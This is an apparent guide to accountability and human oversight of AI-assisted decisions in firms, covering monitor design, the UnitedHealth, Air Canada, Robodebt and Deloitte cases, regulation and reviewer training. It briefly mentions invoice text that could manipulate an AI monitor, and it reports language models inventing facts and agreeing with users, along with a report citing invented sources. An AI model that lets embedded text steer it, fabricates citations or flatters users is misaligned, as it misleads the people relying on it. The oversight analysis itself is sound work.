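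False alarms are a problem even for a monitor that makes different mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the clerk gets about seven false alarms a day, or 150 a month. If only one real problem occurs that month, she may well dismiss it out of habit along with the false alarms. The company can reduce false alarms by having the monitor assess whole invoices instead of single actions.

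AI monitoring may also be expensive. Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring its internal agents and expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee them, according to Tech Policy Press.

For the invoice agent, ordinary software should enforce the spending limits, since adding up payments doesn't require AI and text in an invoice can't manipulate a simple program. An AI monitor is more useful for problems that are hard to write rules for, such as an invoice for work the company would never order. The monitor should be able to hold a payment but not approve one that the rules have blocked. That way, if the monitor fails, the company still has the protection of the rules.

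As with human reviewers, the company should test the monitor on real mistakes as well as planted ones. Suppose it catches 36 of 40 errors that a risk specialist invented but only 14 of 40 that the agent made in the past year. That gap would suggest that the agent and its monitor share blind spots.

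## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

In the payroll incident, the bank's tool read some incomes as zero, and 140 loan applications were refused. Suppose a loan officer had signed each refusal, and one of the applicants, a nurse, had then borrowed the money elsewhere at twice the interest.

The loan officer was responsible for the task of reading the nurse's application with reasonable care. If the payslip was in the file and she signed anyway, she did the task badly. The head of lending is accountable for the outcome. Although she never saw the application, she has to correct the decision and explain why the bank turned away a good customer. The bank would bear legal liability, meaning the duty to pay compensation or a penalty, because the nurse applied to the bank rather than to either employee.

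Any of these three can exist without the others. The head of lending has to answer for the result even though the loan officer, who had two minutes per file, may have done everything she could, and the bank may owe the nurse nothing in law. A bank that confuses the three is likely to retrain the loan officer without fixing the data feed.

### How accountability thins along a chain

When nobody is accountable for a system, the cause is usually a series of reasonable handoffs rather than a deliberate decision. Suppose a data scientist at the loan tool's vendor notes that she tested it almost entirely on salaried applicants. Her sales colleagues write in a brochure that the company validated the tool on a million loans. The bank's purchasing team enters "validated by vendor" on a form, and a risk analyst copies the word "validated" into the approval record. A loan officer then sees that the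 tool predicts a 23% risk for a self-employed applicant, and refuses him.

Nobody in this chain lied, but the one doubt that mattered was lost at the first handoff, and all five can now say they relied on somebody else.

A law firm's article on Mondaq describes a similar pattern in financial firms, where technology, operations, compliance and risk teams each hold part of the accountability and part of the data. It adds that people who are remote from a decision feel less ownership of it, so they are less likely to step in when a result doesn't feel right, even though that instinct has often caught problems that a formal process missed.

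Naming one owner for the whole chain helps only if she is told about the doubts. The approval record should therefore list what nobody has tested, preferably in the tester's own words. With such a record, the head of lending would have had to decide whether to use the tool for self-employed applicants.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when many people share accountability, one person can take much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the failure absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which the public focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had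 left them to take over suddenly.

In a later case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had assessed its risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and had done too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when the car drives itself. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

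Vasquez was partly at fault, but the only person convicted was the one with the least say over how the car worked. A fair way to judge such cases is to ask whether a careful person in the same position, with the same time and information, would probably have prevented the harm. A seeded error test can help answer that. If the bank's officers catch only 30% of the tool's errors, missing one is the normal result of the job as the bank designed it, and disciplining the officer who signed the nurse's refusal would mostly punish that officer for bad luck.

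### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Many older Americans receive their public health insurance, Medicare, through private insurers. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages nursing-home stays for several of these insurers. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, followed several patients. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool predicted a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the 15 days were up, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, said it would stop paying. She stayed for almost three months, and the bill came to nearly $40,000. An outside review body sided with the insurer, but a judge later ruled that the treatment should be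 covered in full.

Former employees described pressure to keep to the tool's estimates. NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the projected days and later narrowed it to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (*STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). STAT's own series, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target and reports that staff who strayed from the estimates could lose their jobs.

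An overall target lets one patient stay longer if others leave early, but it leaves little room. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with a predicted 15 days each, or 300 days in total. One per cent of that is three days. If a single patient needed an extra week, the case manager would have to cut four days from other patients' stays to meet the target.

The company denies that the tool decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. Only doctors, of whom naviHealth has about 122, can deny it, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies.

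Both accounts could be partly true. If the estimate influences when a coordinator opens a review, and a target discourages her from letting the date pass, the doctor will see the file at about the time the tool suggested. The tool would then affect which patients lose their cover even if he never looked at the estimate. There is also evidence that at least one doctor did look. Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old woman no longer qualified. She had a different insurer, and this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

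The most quoted number in the dispute, a 90% error rate, is an allegation by the families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. That is almost no evidence about whether the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate would be lower than 90%, though it could still be very high.

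No court has decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's own insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, the families argue that customers overpaid for a review they didn't get. If an organisation assures its customers that people make the decisions, that assurance may be an enforceable promise.

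Governance records can also become evidence. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, the names of the board's members, and records of how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators.

The managers who set the target could most easily have removed the pressure that former employees describe. The AI Review Board might also have done so, depending on its powers. A doctor could have helped one patient at a time. Patients and their families paid about $220,000 in the named cases, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

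Official inquiries lend some support to the families' account but don't prove it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), told UnitedHealthcare that insurers' staff "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations. They also cited federal figures showing that the company reversed 99.7% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. That figure covers only admissions, so it doesn't measure how often nH Predict's estimates of the length of a stay were wrong.

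### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a much smaller case, but a tribunal has decided it. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

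British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was right and another part wrong.

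Somebody at Air Canada could have prevented the dispute by comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy page. Someone could also have ended it cheaply after an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, though people often cite the ruling as a case about generative AI.

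### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused far more harm, though it did not use AI. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would show him earning A$1,000 in every fortnight for which he had truthfully reported no income, and the government would send him a debt notice. Staff had previously done more to check such discrepancies, including contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the figure was wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

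In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under the scheme. The government agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers bore those costs, but the people who received the demands had already suffered more than financial harm. Two mothers told the royal commission into the scheme that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

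Many people had a chance to stop the scheme. The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The proposal to cabinet left this out. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time, allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask an obvious question about this. He rejects the finding. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department about the errors she was seeing. From that year, tribunal members ruled that individual debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, so the rulings set no precedent, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

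A later inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the government's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The blame for Robodebt did not fall mainly on junior staff. Senior people had the power and the information to stop the scheme, and most of the consequences for them came years later or not at all.

### Deloitte Australia's report

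Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. In 2025, after the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a judge in one of the court cases that brought down Robodebt.

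Deloitte issued a corrected version and repaid the last instalment of its fee, a little under A$100,000. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model for part of the work. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the AI had produced the incorrect references, although this is the most likely explanation. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

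Anyone at Deloitte or in the department could have caught the problem by looking up the references, which would have taken an hour or two and no technical knowledge. The firm and the taxpayer shared the financial cost, with the taxpayer still paying for most of the report. The case is also a good example of a chain of handoffs, because a department that pays a large firm for a review will tend to assume that the firm has checked its own footnotes.

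### What the rules expect of managers and directors

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) goes further than most rules in holding named people accountable. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. A regulator can fine her personally if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator proves that she didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position.

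The manager can pass this "reasonable steps" test even if a failure occurs. She can delegate work, as long as she picks a competent person and follows up. For the loan tool, good evidence would be that she asked how the bank had tested it, read the answer, and acted when complaints rose.

The regulators have applied a similar standard to technology before. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly and got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word without checking it would be in a similar position.

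The regime has no senior manager role specifically for AI. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need when AI could harm customers. The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach in its reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Most participants at the meetings described in the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. That is understandable from firms that like flexible rules, but the lack of detail leaves individual managers to guess what "reasonable" means for a system whose workings nobody can fully explain.

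Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, holds institutions accountable for the AI they use, even when it comes from a vendor, The Straits Times reports. An insurer therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming its vendor, though it may be able to recover some of its losses under the contract. Under separate MAS guidelines from 2020, institutions should also identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions.

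Company directors owe duties in every sector, and these are usually harder to breach. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, whose courts hold directors liable for poor oversight only if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no process for monitoring food safety. UK directors must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, which is a stricter standard on paper, although few shareholders sue over it.

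The payroll incident would probably turn out differently under each set of rules. If a simple daily check would have caught the zero incomes, and the fault led the bank to break a rule, a British regulator could ask why the responsible senior manager hadn't made sure the check was in place. MAS would hold the bank to account even if the payroll supplier caused the fault. Delaware directors would probably be safe if they received regular reports on the tool and no one had warned them of a problem. Their position would be much worse if the reports had shown refusals rising for three months and the minutes recorded no discussion of it.

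### Can a risk officer end up in the crumple zone?

Suppose a risk manager receives the loan tool's paperwork on Monday. The head of lending has already told the board that the tool will launch on Friday, and the form has only one box, marked "approved". She signs. Six months later a regulator asks who approved the tool, and the only name on the form is hers.

She is now in a moral crumple zone, because her signature makes the decision look like hers even though she had no time to test the tool and no realistic way to stop it. This is another reason to let the risk function block a launch without asking it to approve one. If an organisation wants a signature anyway, the signature should cover only what the signatory did. "I reviewed the results on 5,000 past applications and did not see the vendor's training data" is much safer for her than "approved", and more useful to the next reader.

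Recorded dissent is the protection most within her control. It works best when it is specific, dated and states what would change her mind, such as a test on 500 self-employed applicants. A standard warning that AI carries risks protects nobody, since she would have written the same about any tool. Robodebt also shows the limits of written dissent. The lawyers' warning helped a royal commission establish, nine years later, who had known what, but it did not help the people who received the debts because it never reached the cabinet.

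Risk professionals therefore need a way to take an objection to the board without going through the executive who wants the launch. The chief risk officer could meet the board's risk committee regularly without other managers present, and the committee could have a say in her pay and dismissal. Officers of Delaware companies may have a legal duty to use this route. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight within their own area, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards. The case concerned a head of human resources, but the reasoning seems to apply to a chief risk officer who learns that an AI tool is harming customers and doesn't report it.

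A real power to refuse is the chief risk officer's strongest protection, but it also exposes her more. If she can block the launch and the chief executive has to overrule her in writing, nobody can later claim that her silence meant consent. But if she could have blocked it and didn't, it is fair to hold her accountable for that choice. A regulator could also examine her decision at banks, insurers and the largest other firms in Britain, where the chief risk officer is a senior manager under the SM&CR.

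These protections can make a risk function too cautious. A risk officer who allows a harmful tool may lose her job, while one who delays a good tool rarely hears about it again. The Bank of England's roundtables found that second-line staff were cautious about AI, which may slow firms down. Participants suggested that this might be due to a shortage of expertise and the wish to show regulators that everything complies, but they disagreed about whether this much caution was right. An organisation can reduce the bias by requiring the same written reasons for refusing a launch as for approving one, and by telling the board what customers have lost through delays.

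### Should firms rely on review of single outputs?

Officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think that relying on a person to check each output is an inadequate way to manage generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use it, as they would have done before AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, made a narrower point in June 2026 when she called relying on a human in the loop for every AI agent action "unlikely to be realistic", FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports.

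The cases above mostly support the officials. Checking each of UnitedHealth's denials would not remove a target that rewards staff for keeping to an estimate. A clerk reviewing individual Robodebt letters could have corrected some of them, but the method was unlawful, and only someone responsible for the whole scheme could end it. Making one person accountable for the process also makes it harder to blame a reviewer for a bad design. Reviewers miss many errors in experiments, so a firm that relies on them alone is taking a risk it probably hasn't measured.

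However, someone responsible for a whole process mainly sees totals and averages. If the bank's tool wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, the head of lending may reasonably report that the tool is working within its limits. The nurse has still been refused a loan, and her payslip can't help her unless somebody looks at it. She may also have a legal right to a decision based on her own circumstances.

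Very few people harmed by a decision use the usual remedy, which is to complain or appeal. If the figure in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is even roughly right, about 998 of every 1,000 people who lose their cover never appeal, and many of them will be ill, old or unaware that they can. Millam's family had to fight through three levels of appeal while the bills mounted. A review before the decision takes effect doesn't depend on the patient being able to keep appealing.

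People who read individual cases can also find faults in the process. Colleen Taylor saw what was wrong with Robodebt because she worked on the files. At the bank, a loan officer spotted the payroll fault, which the monthly report might not have shown for weeks. A firm that removes individual review loses the people who notice such faults, as well as the corrections they make to individual cases.

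It therefore makes sense to keep individual review for decisions that take something important away from a person, such as credit, medical cover, a job or a benefit, and to drop it for most of an invoice agent's 720 daily actions. The reviewer should answer only for the care she takes with each file. The head of lending should answer for how many files the reviewer gets, how long she has for each, what share of the errors she catches, and what happens when she reports a pattern.

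## Which skills do these roles require?

A loan officer can answer for how carefully she reviews an application only if she can recognise a bad refusal, which a general course on AI is unlikely to teach her. She sees one application at a time, while the risk specialist has data on thousands. The chief risk officer gets a page of results, and the auditor works from the others' records. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that, in oversight generally, people who judge single outputs need knowledge of the field, while people who monitor the system need benchmarks to compare it with.

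| Role | Must know | Must be able to do | Must have authority to | A task that would show competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of single outputs | Lending, the applicant's rights, where the tool tends to go wrong | Form her own view of a file and explain it | Reverse the output, ask for more information, take longer | Review 20 files, find the four wrong refusals and leave the 16 sound ones alone |
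| AI risk specialist (second line) | Statistics, how AI systems fail, the bank's limits | Design a test, question a vendor, write a limit | See the data and the vendor's documents, block a launch | Find the flaw in a vendor's accuracy claim |
| Chief risk officer | The bank's business, its risk appetite, what the test results mean for customers | Turn results into a decision and defend it | Block or suspend a tool, speak to the board alone | Write a one-page recommendation on a profitable tool that refuses too many good customers, then defend it to a chief executive who wants to launch |
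| Internal auditor | Audit evidence, sampling, how the tool's process is meant to work | Trace a decision from start to finish and recalculate reported figures | See any record, interview any employee, report to the board | Work out which version, cut-off and reviewer produced a refusal four months ago |

The reviewer's task includes sound refusals to test whether the officer can tell them from wrong ones, since an officer could find every error by overturning all 20. The auditor's task also tests the bank, because even a good auditor will fail it if the bank hasn't kept the log.

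### The technical knowledge

A single accuracy figure can be badly misleading when a tool is used to detect something rare. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90 of them, but also 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest claims. It has classified 9,495 claims correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A tool that never flagged any claim would be 99% accurate. Yet only 90 of the 585 claims the insurer's tool flagged, about 15%, were fraudulent.

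The base rate is the share of claims that are actually fraudulent. If the vendor tested the same tool on 5,000 frauds and 5,000 honest claims, it would flag 4,750 claims, and 95% of those would be frauds. The percentage would be higher because the test had fifty times as many frauds as the insurer's real claims do, not because the tool had improved. A risk specialist who reads "95% of flagged claims were fraudulent" in a brochure should therefore ask what share of the test claims were frauds.

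A tool can also do well in a test by using information it won't have in live use. Suppose a vendor trains a loan tool on old accounts that record how many reminder letters each borrower received. Borrowers who default get many letters, so this field predicts default very well, but a new applicant hasn't received any. The specialist should check whether the bank would have known the value of each field on the day it made the decision. She should also ask for a test on loans made later than those used in training, because the tool will have to work in economic conditions that its training data doesn't cover.

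Drift means that a tool gets worse because its surroundings have changed. If a bank starts lending to students, the spread of risk scores will probably shift, and the population stability index can detect that shift. But if living costs rise, people with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often. The tool might still predict that 5% of a group will default when 8% do. The index would stay at zero because the scores haven't changed. The problem would show up only in the repayment records, which arrive months late.

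Measures of bias can contradict each other. A lending tool might assess two groups of 1,000 applicants each, in which 100 people from group A and 200 from group B would default if they got a loan. The tool refuses 60% of the future defaulters in each group, and half of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. By those measures it treats the groups alike. But it also refuses 60 of the 900 good payers in group A (6.7%) and 120 of the 800 in group B (15%), so good payers in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused.

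Better software would not fully solve this. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows that when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool whose predictions are equally reliable for both groups can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. So when a vendor says a tool "passed the bias test", the specialist needs to know which measure the vendor chose, and the bank should decide whether it is the right one.

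Risk professionals who oversee language models need some knowledge that a statistics course may not cover. These models invent facts, leave things out and tend to agree with the user. An officer who asks "Is this income too irregular?" may get a yes, and a colleague who asks "Is this income steady enough?" about the same payslips may also get a yes. Asking a model to justify its answer is a weak check, because the justification is more generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

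Finally, the specialist must be able to interpret an evaluation. Suppose a vendor reports that its new version got 92% of 200 cases right, and the old version got 90% of another 200. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse to 8 points better, so this is hardly evidence of an improvement. She should also find out who chose the cases, who decided what counted as right, and whether the version tested is the one the bank will get.

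### Judgement, questions, limits and pressure

Much of what a reviewer needs to know comes from experience in the field rather than technical training. For example, a nurse's pay can fall by a fifth in a month when she works fewer night shifts. A lending tool may flag the drop as a sign of trouble, while a loan officer who has lent to hospital staff for years would check the previous three payslips. Without this knowledge, a reviewer can add little to the tool's answer.

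Questioning experts is a skill people can learn. A data scientist might tell the chief risk officer that the loan tool has an "AUC of 0.85". This means that if you pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the tool will have given the defaulter the higher risk score 85% of the time. That figure is respectable, but it doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it doesn't measure how many good customers the bank turns away. The chief risk officer needs to ask, "At our cut-off of 20%, how many of the people we refuse would have paid us back, and how do you know?" She doesn't need to know the formula for AUC to ask this.

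Writing limits is harder than it looks. Nobody can act on "The tool must treat applicants fairly." A usable limit might read: "Each month a senior officer rechecks 100 refusals chosen at random. If she would have approved more than eight, the head of lending stops using the tool's recommendations within one working day." This limit names a measure, a number, a person and an action. A quick way to test a draft is to give two colleagues the same month's figures and ask each separately whether the bank has breached the limit.

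Holding a position under pressure may be the hardest of these skills to teach. A head of lending might tell the specialist that a competitor has already launched, that the board is expecting the tool, and that she is the only one still objecting. None of this is evidence about the tool. If the specialist writes down before the meeting what would change her mind, she can respond to a new test result without yielding to repeated requests. A team can rehearse such meetings with a colleague playing the head of lending. This takes about an hour, though there seems to be no research on whether it helps AI risk staff resist pressure.

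### How much technical depth does a risk professional need?

Geoffrey Kovesdy, who advises companies on risk management at Deloitte, writes that risk professionals should combine data fluency with expertise in controls and professional judgement, but don't need to become data scientists. Deloitte has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps companies redesign their risk functions, but some well-known failures support his view. It didn't take knowledge of machine learning to see that Robodebt's averaging would assign income to people for the half of the year they hadn't worked, or that a report cited works that don't exist. Technical knowledge also dates quickly, and a technical specialist may spend time improving a model that the organisation shouldn't be using.

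The argument for technical expertise is that some errors show up only when someone examines the data. A generalist who read about the tool trained on reminder letters would see an excellent test result and wouldn't know to question it. Effective challenge, as US bank regulators define it, requires expertise as well as independence, and being able to talk fluently with the vendor is no substitute for that expertise.

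Kovesdy is probably right about most people in a risk function, but at least one person reviewing a high-risk tool must be able to reproduce the vendor's headline figure from the raw test data. If nobody at the bank can do that, the bank is trusting the vendor, however many people discuss the report. The chief risk officer can leave the calculation to a colleague but must be able to explain what the result means for customers.

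It is therefore better to require depth of the team as a whole than of each member. A large bank might need several such specialists. A firm of thirty people can't employ one, but its finance manager could do the fraud calculation above in a spreadsheet, and it could hire an outside statistician for a few days before buying any system that makes decisions about people.

### What the rules demand

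Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy, which roughly means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly and recognise its risks. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including email assistants. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and added that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

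The measures must take account of what staff already know, where the organisation uses the AI, and the people it uses the AI on. They also cover contractors and others who operate the systems on the organisation's behalf. The European Union said it made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones. The European Commission had first proposed moving the duty from organisations to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

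An organisation should document its training and awareness programmes but doesn't have to certify that any individual employee is competent, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The duty for high-risk systems is stricter. From 2 December 2027, the people who oversee a credit tool in the EU must have the necessary competence, training and authority. An hour-long video about chatbots might therefore count as a training measure for staff who use an email assistant, but it would be poor evidence that a loan officer can judge whether a refusal is sound.

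In Singapore, MAS's final Guidelines call for adequate staff capability by 7 October 2028, Lianhe Zaobao reports. Under the draft, institutions were to use recruitment, training and regular reviews to ensure that the people who develop or deploy AI were competent and conducted themselves properly, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. They were also to review regularly whether their AI teams had enough capacity, Mondaq notes. Two excellent specialists may be too few for a bank with forty tools waiting for their attention.

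In its principle on competence, COSO warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure." It recommends training that matches each person's role, which is more useful than a single course for everyone. Most staff need to know what they may use AI for and when to escalate a problem. Engineers need to know about secure prompting, reducing bias and controlling changes, and managers need to know how to interpret performance figures. COSO adds that organisations may have to recruit people who understand AI into audit, compliance and risk.

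Neither the AI Act nor COSO requires a minimum number of training hours or an exam. That is sensible because the roles differ so much, but it also lets an organisation report how many people finished a course without finding out what they learned.

### What the credentials cover

Professional bodies sell certificates in these skills. ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and risk professionals, offers Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR). The IAPP, the privacy association, offers the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP). The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), best known for its financial risk exams, offers the Risk and AI certificate (RAI).

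| | Content | Entry conditions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAIR | AI risk governance, risks across a system's life, running an AI risk programme | Aimed at experienced staff who already hold a professional certification | Multiple-choice exam |
| IAPP's AIGP | How AI works, the laws and standards that apply, governing its development and use | None | Multiple-choice exam of 100 questions |
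| GARP's RAI | AI methods, their risks, ethics, governance of data and models | None | Multiple-choice exam of 80 questions |

The certifying bodies revise their syllabuses and entry rules, so anyone about to pay should check the current versions. The AIGP suits a lawyer or privacy officer who has to work out which rules apply to a tool. The RAI is most useful to someone who needs to understand the methods, and the AAIR is closest to the work of someone who already runs risk assessments. None of them is designed for the loan officer, who would learn more from going through fifty past refusals with a patient colleague.

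All three issuers earn money from exams and study materials, so they have a reason to describe the skills as urgent. ISACA's *The Changing Role of Risk Practitioners in Owning and Explaining AI Risk* argues that the need for "advanced AI risk capabilities" is growing, which may well be true. Readers must give their contact details to see the rest of the paper.

No published study appears to show that holders of any of these certificates oversee AI better than other people. Even if certificate holders did perform better, the reason might be that keen and capable staff are more likely to sit the exam. A multiple-choice test can establish that a candidate knows what a base rate is, but not that she would notice one missing from a long vendor report or object in front of the head of lending. An employer could reasonably use a certificate to decide whom to interview, and then give the candidate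 the task from the table.

### Does training make reviewers better?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports the trial that comes closest to this question. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

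The doctors who got only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who got some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These doctors had twenty hours of training, much more than most employers would give a reviewer, and faulty advice still lowered their scores.

We can't tell from this trial whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had been trained. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points to the same faulty advice, in which case the course helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 14. Finding out would require four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or faulty advice. The effect of training would be the difference between the trained and untrained doctors' losses. Measuring it as precisely as Qazi and colleagues measured their gap would take about four times as many doctors,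 or roughly 176.

Some evidence suggests that training helps people get more out of correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when the doctors have had AI-literacy training. But rejecting bad advice is a different skill, and a course that increases trust in the tool could make people better at using good advice but worse at rejecting bad advice.

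Letting people experience an AI's failures in training looks more promising than telling them about the failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated control system with the help of an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid make occasional mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although not completely. The experiment was small and the aid was not modern AI, but the finding fits with the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, where warning professionals that the AI might discriminate didn't make them follow it any less.

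A bank can test its own training, but the errors it plants in live work are too few to show whether the training helps. With 60 a year, split between trained and untrained officers, the difference in catch rates would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, which could easily hide a rise from 50% to 65%. Practice files provide more data sooner. If officers work through a few hundred planted errors before and after the course, using different files each time, the bank will have a much better idea of whether the course worked. It should also count the sound refusals they overturn, since a course can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from sound decisions.

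### Can people lose the skill they are meant to apply?

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) suggests that using AI can erode doctors' own skills. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

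If the AI caused the whole fall, doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. During the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the earlier rate without AI. Since such tools usually raise detection, something besides lost skill may have contributed to the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to get noticeably worse.

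The study gives a bank good reason to measure whether its loan officers are losing their skills, but it doesn't predict the result. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on sustained visual attention, which may fade faster than a loan officer's knowledge of payslips.

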